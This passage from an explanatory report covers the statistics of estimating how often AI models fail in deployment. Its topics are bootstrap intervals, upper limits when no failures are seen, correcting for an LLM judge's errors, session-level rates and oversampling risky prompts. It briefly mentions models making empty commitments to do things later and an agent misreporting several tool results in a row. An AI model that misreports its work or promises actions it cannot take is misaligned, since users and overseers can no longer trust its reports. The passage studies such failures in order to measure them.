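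A cluster bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation and also works for reweighted rates. Software draws users at random, with replacement, and keeps all the prompts from each user it draws. It then recalculates the weights and the failure rate, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting failure rates form the 95% confidence interval. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for grouped standard errors and related calculations.

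Tang and colleagues used this method for their benchmark of reminders and other requests for later action. The failure rate was 45.9%, with a 95% interval of 41.7% to 50.1% when they grouped the four models' responses by request. Treating all 1,172 responses as independent would have made the interval about two thirds as wide.

The right group depends on what the evaluator wants to generalise to. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the choice for SWE-bench, whose tasks come from a limited number of repositories. Drawing new tasks within each repository keeps the mix of repositories fixed. Drawing whole repositories accounts for features of a codebase that affect all its tasks, so it is more suitable for predicting failures in other people's projects. For chat logs, the natural group is the user. WildChat's hashed IP addresses roughly identify users, but LMSYS-Chat-1M's records don't. If the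 benchmark's maker has produced several tasks from each seed, grouping by user also keeps those together.

As with the repeated runs of Memphis, asking a model the same question many times doesn't replace new prompts. In an example by Miller, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, unlimited repeats reduce the variance of the average score by only two thirds.

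### When no failures occur

A benchmark that finds no failures still leaves room for a small failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper limit of approximately:

upper limit = 3 ÷ n

With 100,000 samples, the limit is 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000. Showing that a model fails less than once in 100,000 replies would take about 300,000 samples without a failure.

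Measuring the rate of a rare failure precisely takes far more data than setting an upper limit on it. According to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate requires about 10 million samples. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found 8 failures in 100,000 samples from one model. That model's true failure rate could plausibly be from about 3.5 to 16 in 100,000.

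The upper limit of 3 ÷ n is much too low if the samples are repeats of a few prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collects 9,000 replies per model from 90 prompts. If a model never failed, using n = 9,000 would give a limit of 0.03%, but that limit would apply only to new replies to the same 90 prompts. The model could still fail every time on as many as 3.3% (3 ÷ 90) of other prompts.

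The limit also assumes that the evaluator notices every failure. Williams and colleagues were more cautious when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 samples of ChatGPT traffic. They assumed that their audit would reliably find a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. These assumptions gave a threshold rate of 0.00286%, or an average of about 20 occurrences in the sample. If the audit caught every failure and looked for only one kind, finding none in the same sample would give an upper limit of about 0.0004%.

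### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of its replies. An LLM judge catches 90% of the failures (its sensitivity) but also flags 1% of the good replies (its false-positive rate). The judge then flags 0.001 × 90% + 0.999 × 1%, or about 1.1%, of all replies. That is about eleven times the true failure rate, and only about one in twelve flagged replies is a real failure.

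If the model failed on 30% of the tasks in a targeted benchmark, the same judge would flag 27.7% of all tasks, which is close to the true rate. So a judge that barely affects the benchmark rate can make the measured deployment rate almost meaningless.

The standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, reverses the calculation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for failure rates as follows:

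true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.1%. Evaluators estimate the judge's two error rates by comparing its labels with human labels on a set of replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this comparison. If a benchmark has several types of request, evaluators should correct the rate for each type before reweighting, because the judge's error rates may differ between types.

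For rare failures, the correction is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate were 1% but evaluators thought it was 0.9%, they would estimate a failure rate of 0.21%, about twice the true rate of 0.1%. If they thought it was 1.1%, their estimate would be negative. Even if they measured the false-positive rate on 10,000 replies that people had labelled as good, its standard error would be 0.1 percentage points, as large as the failure rate.

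A typical set of human labels is much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses 164 labelled pairs to correct GPT-5.4's judgments of whether two review comments are similar. GPT-5.4 wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, so its true false-positive rate could be from about 0.7% to 9%. A set of this size may be enough to correct the rate of a common outcome, but it is too small to correct the rate of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies.

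It's much cheaper for people to check a sample of the flagged replies:

true rate = flagged rate × share of flags that are correct ÷ sensitivity

If people check 200 flagged replies in the example, they should find about 17 real failures. If the sensitivity is known, the estimated rate of 0.1% has a standard error of only about 0.02 percentage points. But checking flagged replies gives no information about the failures the judge missed, so to estimate sensitivity, people also have to find failures among unflagged replies or use known failures from elsewhere.

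Tang and colleagues checked flags this way for WildChat but didn't correct for missed failures. People checked only 49 flagged empty commitments, so the true share of correct flags could be anywhere from 7.1% to 26.7%. The estimate is 0.39 empty commitments per 1,000 replies, but this uncertainty alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

The share of flags that are correct on a benchmark doesn't carry over to real use, because false alarms make up more of the flags when failures are rarer. The false-positive rate may carry over, but only if the judge makes mistakes equally often in both settings. It might not, because the stories and draft emails that cause many of WildChat's false alarms are rare in the benchmark's replies.

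Using one correction for several models is risky for the same reason. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied judges that marked two models' answers to biology questions as right or wrong. For one judge, sensitivity minus the false-positive rate was 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. The correction divides by this difference, so a low value magnifies any error. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models produced a confident ranking that put the less accurate model higher. Human labels for each model's answers would have shown that the judge's error rates differed between the two.

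### From turns to sessions

Benchmarks often count failures per reply, while a user may care more about whether anything goes wrong in a whole session. If every turn has the same independent chance of failure p, the chance of at least one failure in a session of k turns is:

session rate = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a failure rate of 0.2% per turn, 3.9% of 20-turn sessions would contain at least one failure if failures were independent, but they probably are not. A broken tool may lead an agent to misreport several results in a row, and a false statement that stays in the conversation can affect later replies. But a user who notices a mistake may correct the agent and prevent the next one.

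Unless failures are assumed to be independent across turns, the per-turn rate gives only a range for the share of sessions that contain a failure. That share is 0.2% if every turn fails in each affected session, and 4.0% if no session has more than one failure. The formula's figure is therefore close to the maximum, and the true session rate could be much lower if failures cluster.

Differences in session length also matter when failures are common. At a failure rate of 5% per turn, the formula gives a session rate of 64% for sessions of 20 turns. If half the sessions have one turn and half have 39, the average length is still 20, but the session rate is only 46%. Evaluators should apply the formula to each length separately and average the results, weighting each length by its share of sessions. They also need to check that the per-turn rate is the same in short and long sessions.

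A per-turn rate measured on single replies, as in deployment simulation, also leaves out failures that build up over a session. Where possible, evaluators should sample whole sessions and directly count those that contain a failure.

### Oversampling risky prompts

When evaluators sample replies uniformly, most of what they review contains no failure. They can instead sample suspicious prompts or replies more often and correct for this by dividing each result by the probability that it was sampled.

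Tang and colleagues used this design to look for empty promises in WildChat. Their checker examined only about 1 in 21 of the replies without suspicious wording such as "I'll", so each empty promise it found there counted as about 21. Examining every reply would have cost more than five times as much. The sample was worth including because replies without suspicious wording made up an estimated 14% of those with an empty promise.

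*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* finds the risky inputs automatically. Its method starts with a small number of test runs and repeatedly shifts the sampling towards inputs on which the model fails. It then weights the results to recover the failure rate under the original distribution. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for very rare failures, since a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million.

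Oversampling risky conversations depends on a good idea of where the risks are. Suppose a filter marks 1% of conversations as risky. The model fails in 1 of every 1,000 of these and 1 of every million others, for an overall rate of 1.1 in 100,000. In a uniform sample of 100,000 conversations, an evaluator would expect about one failure. With 50,000 from each group, the evaluator would probably find about 50 failures in the risky group and none in the other.

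The second design measures the failure rate in the risky group far better. But even with no failures among 50,000 other conversations, the rate there could be as high as 6 in 100,000, which is several times the estimated overall rate. A uniform sample with one failure would give a slightly lower upper limit for the overall rate, at 4.7 in 100,000. Oversampling is therefore best for measuring known risks and comparing models on them, while setting a limit on all failures still requires many ordinary conversations. Neither design can detect a failure that depends on a new ability that no prompt in the old conversations elicits.
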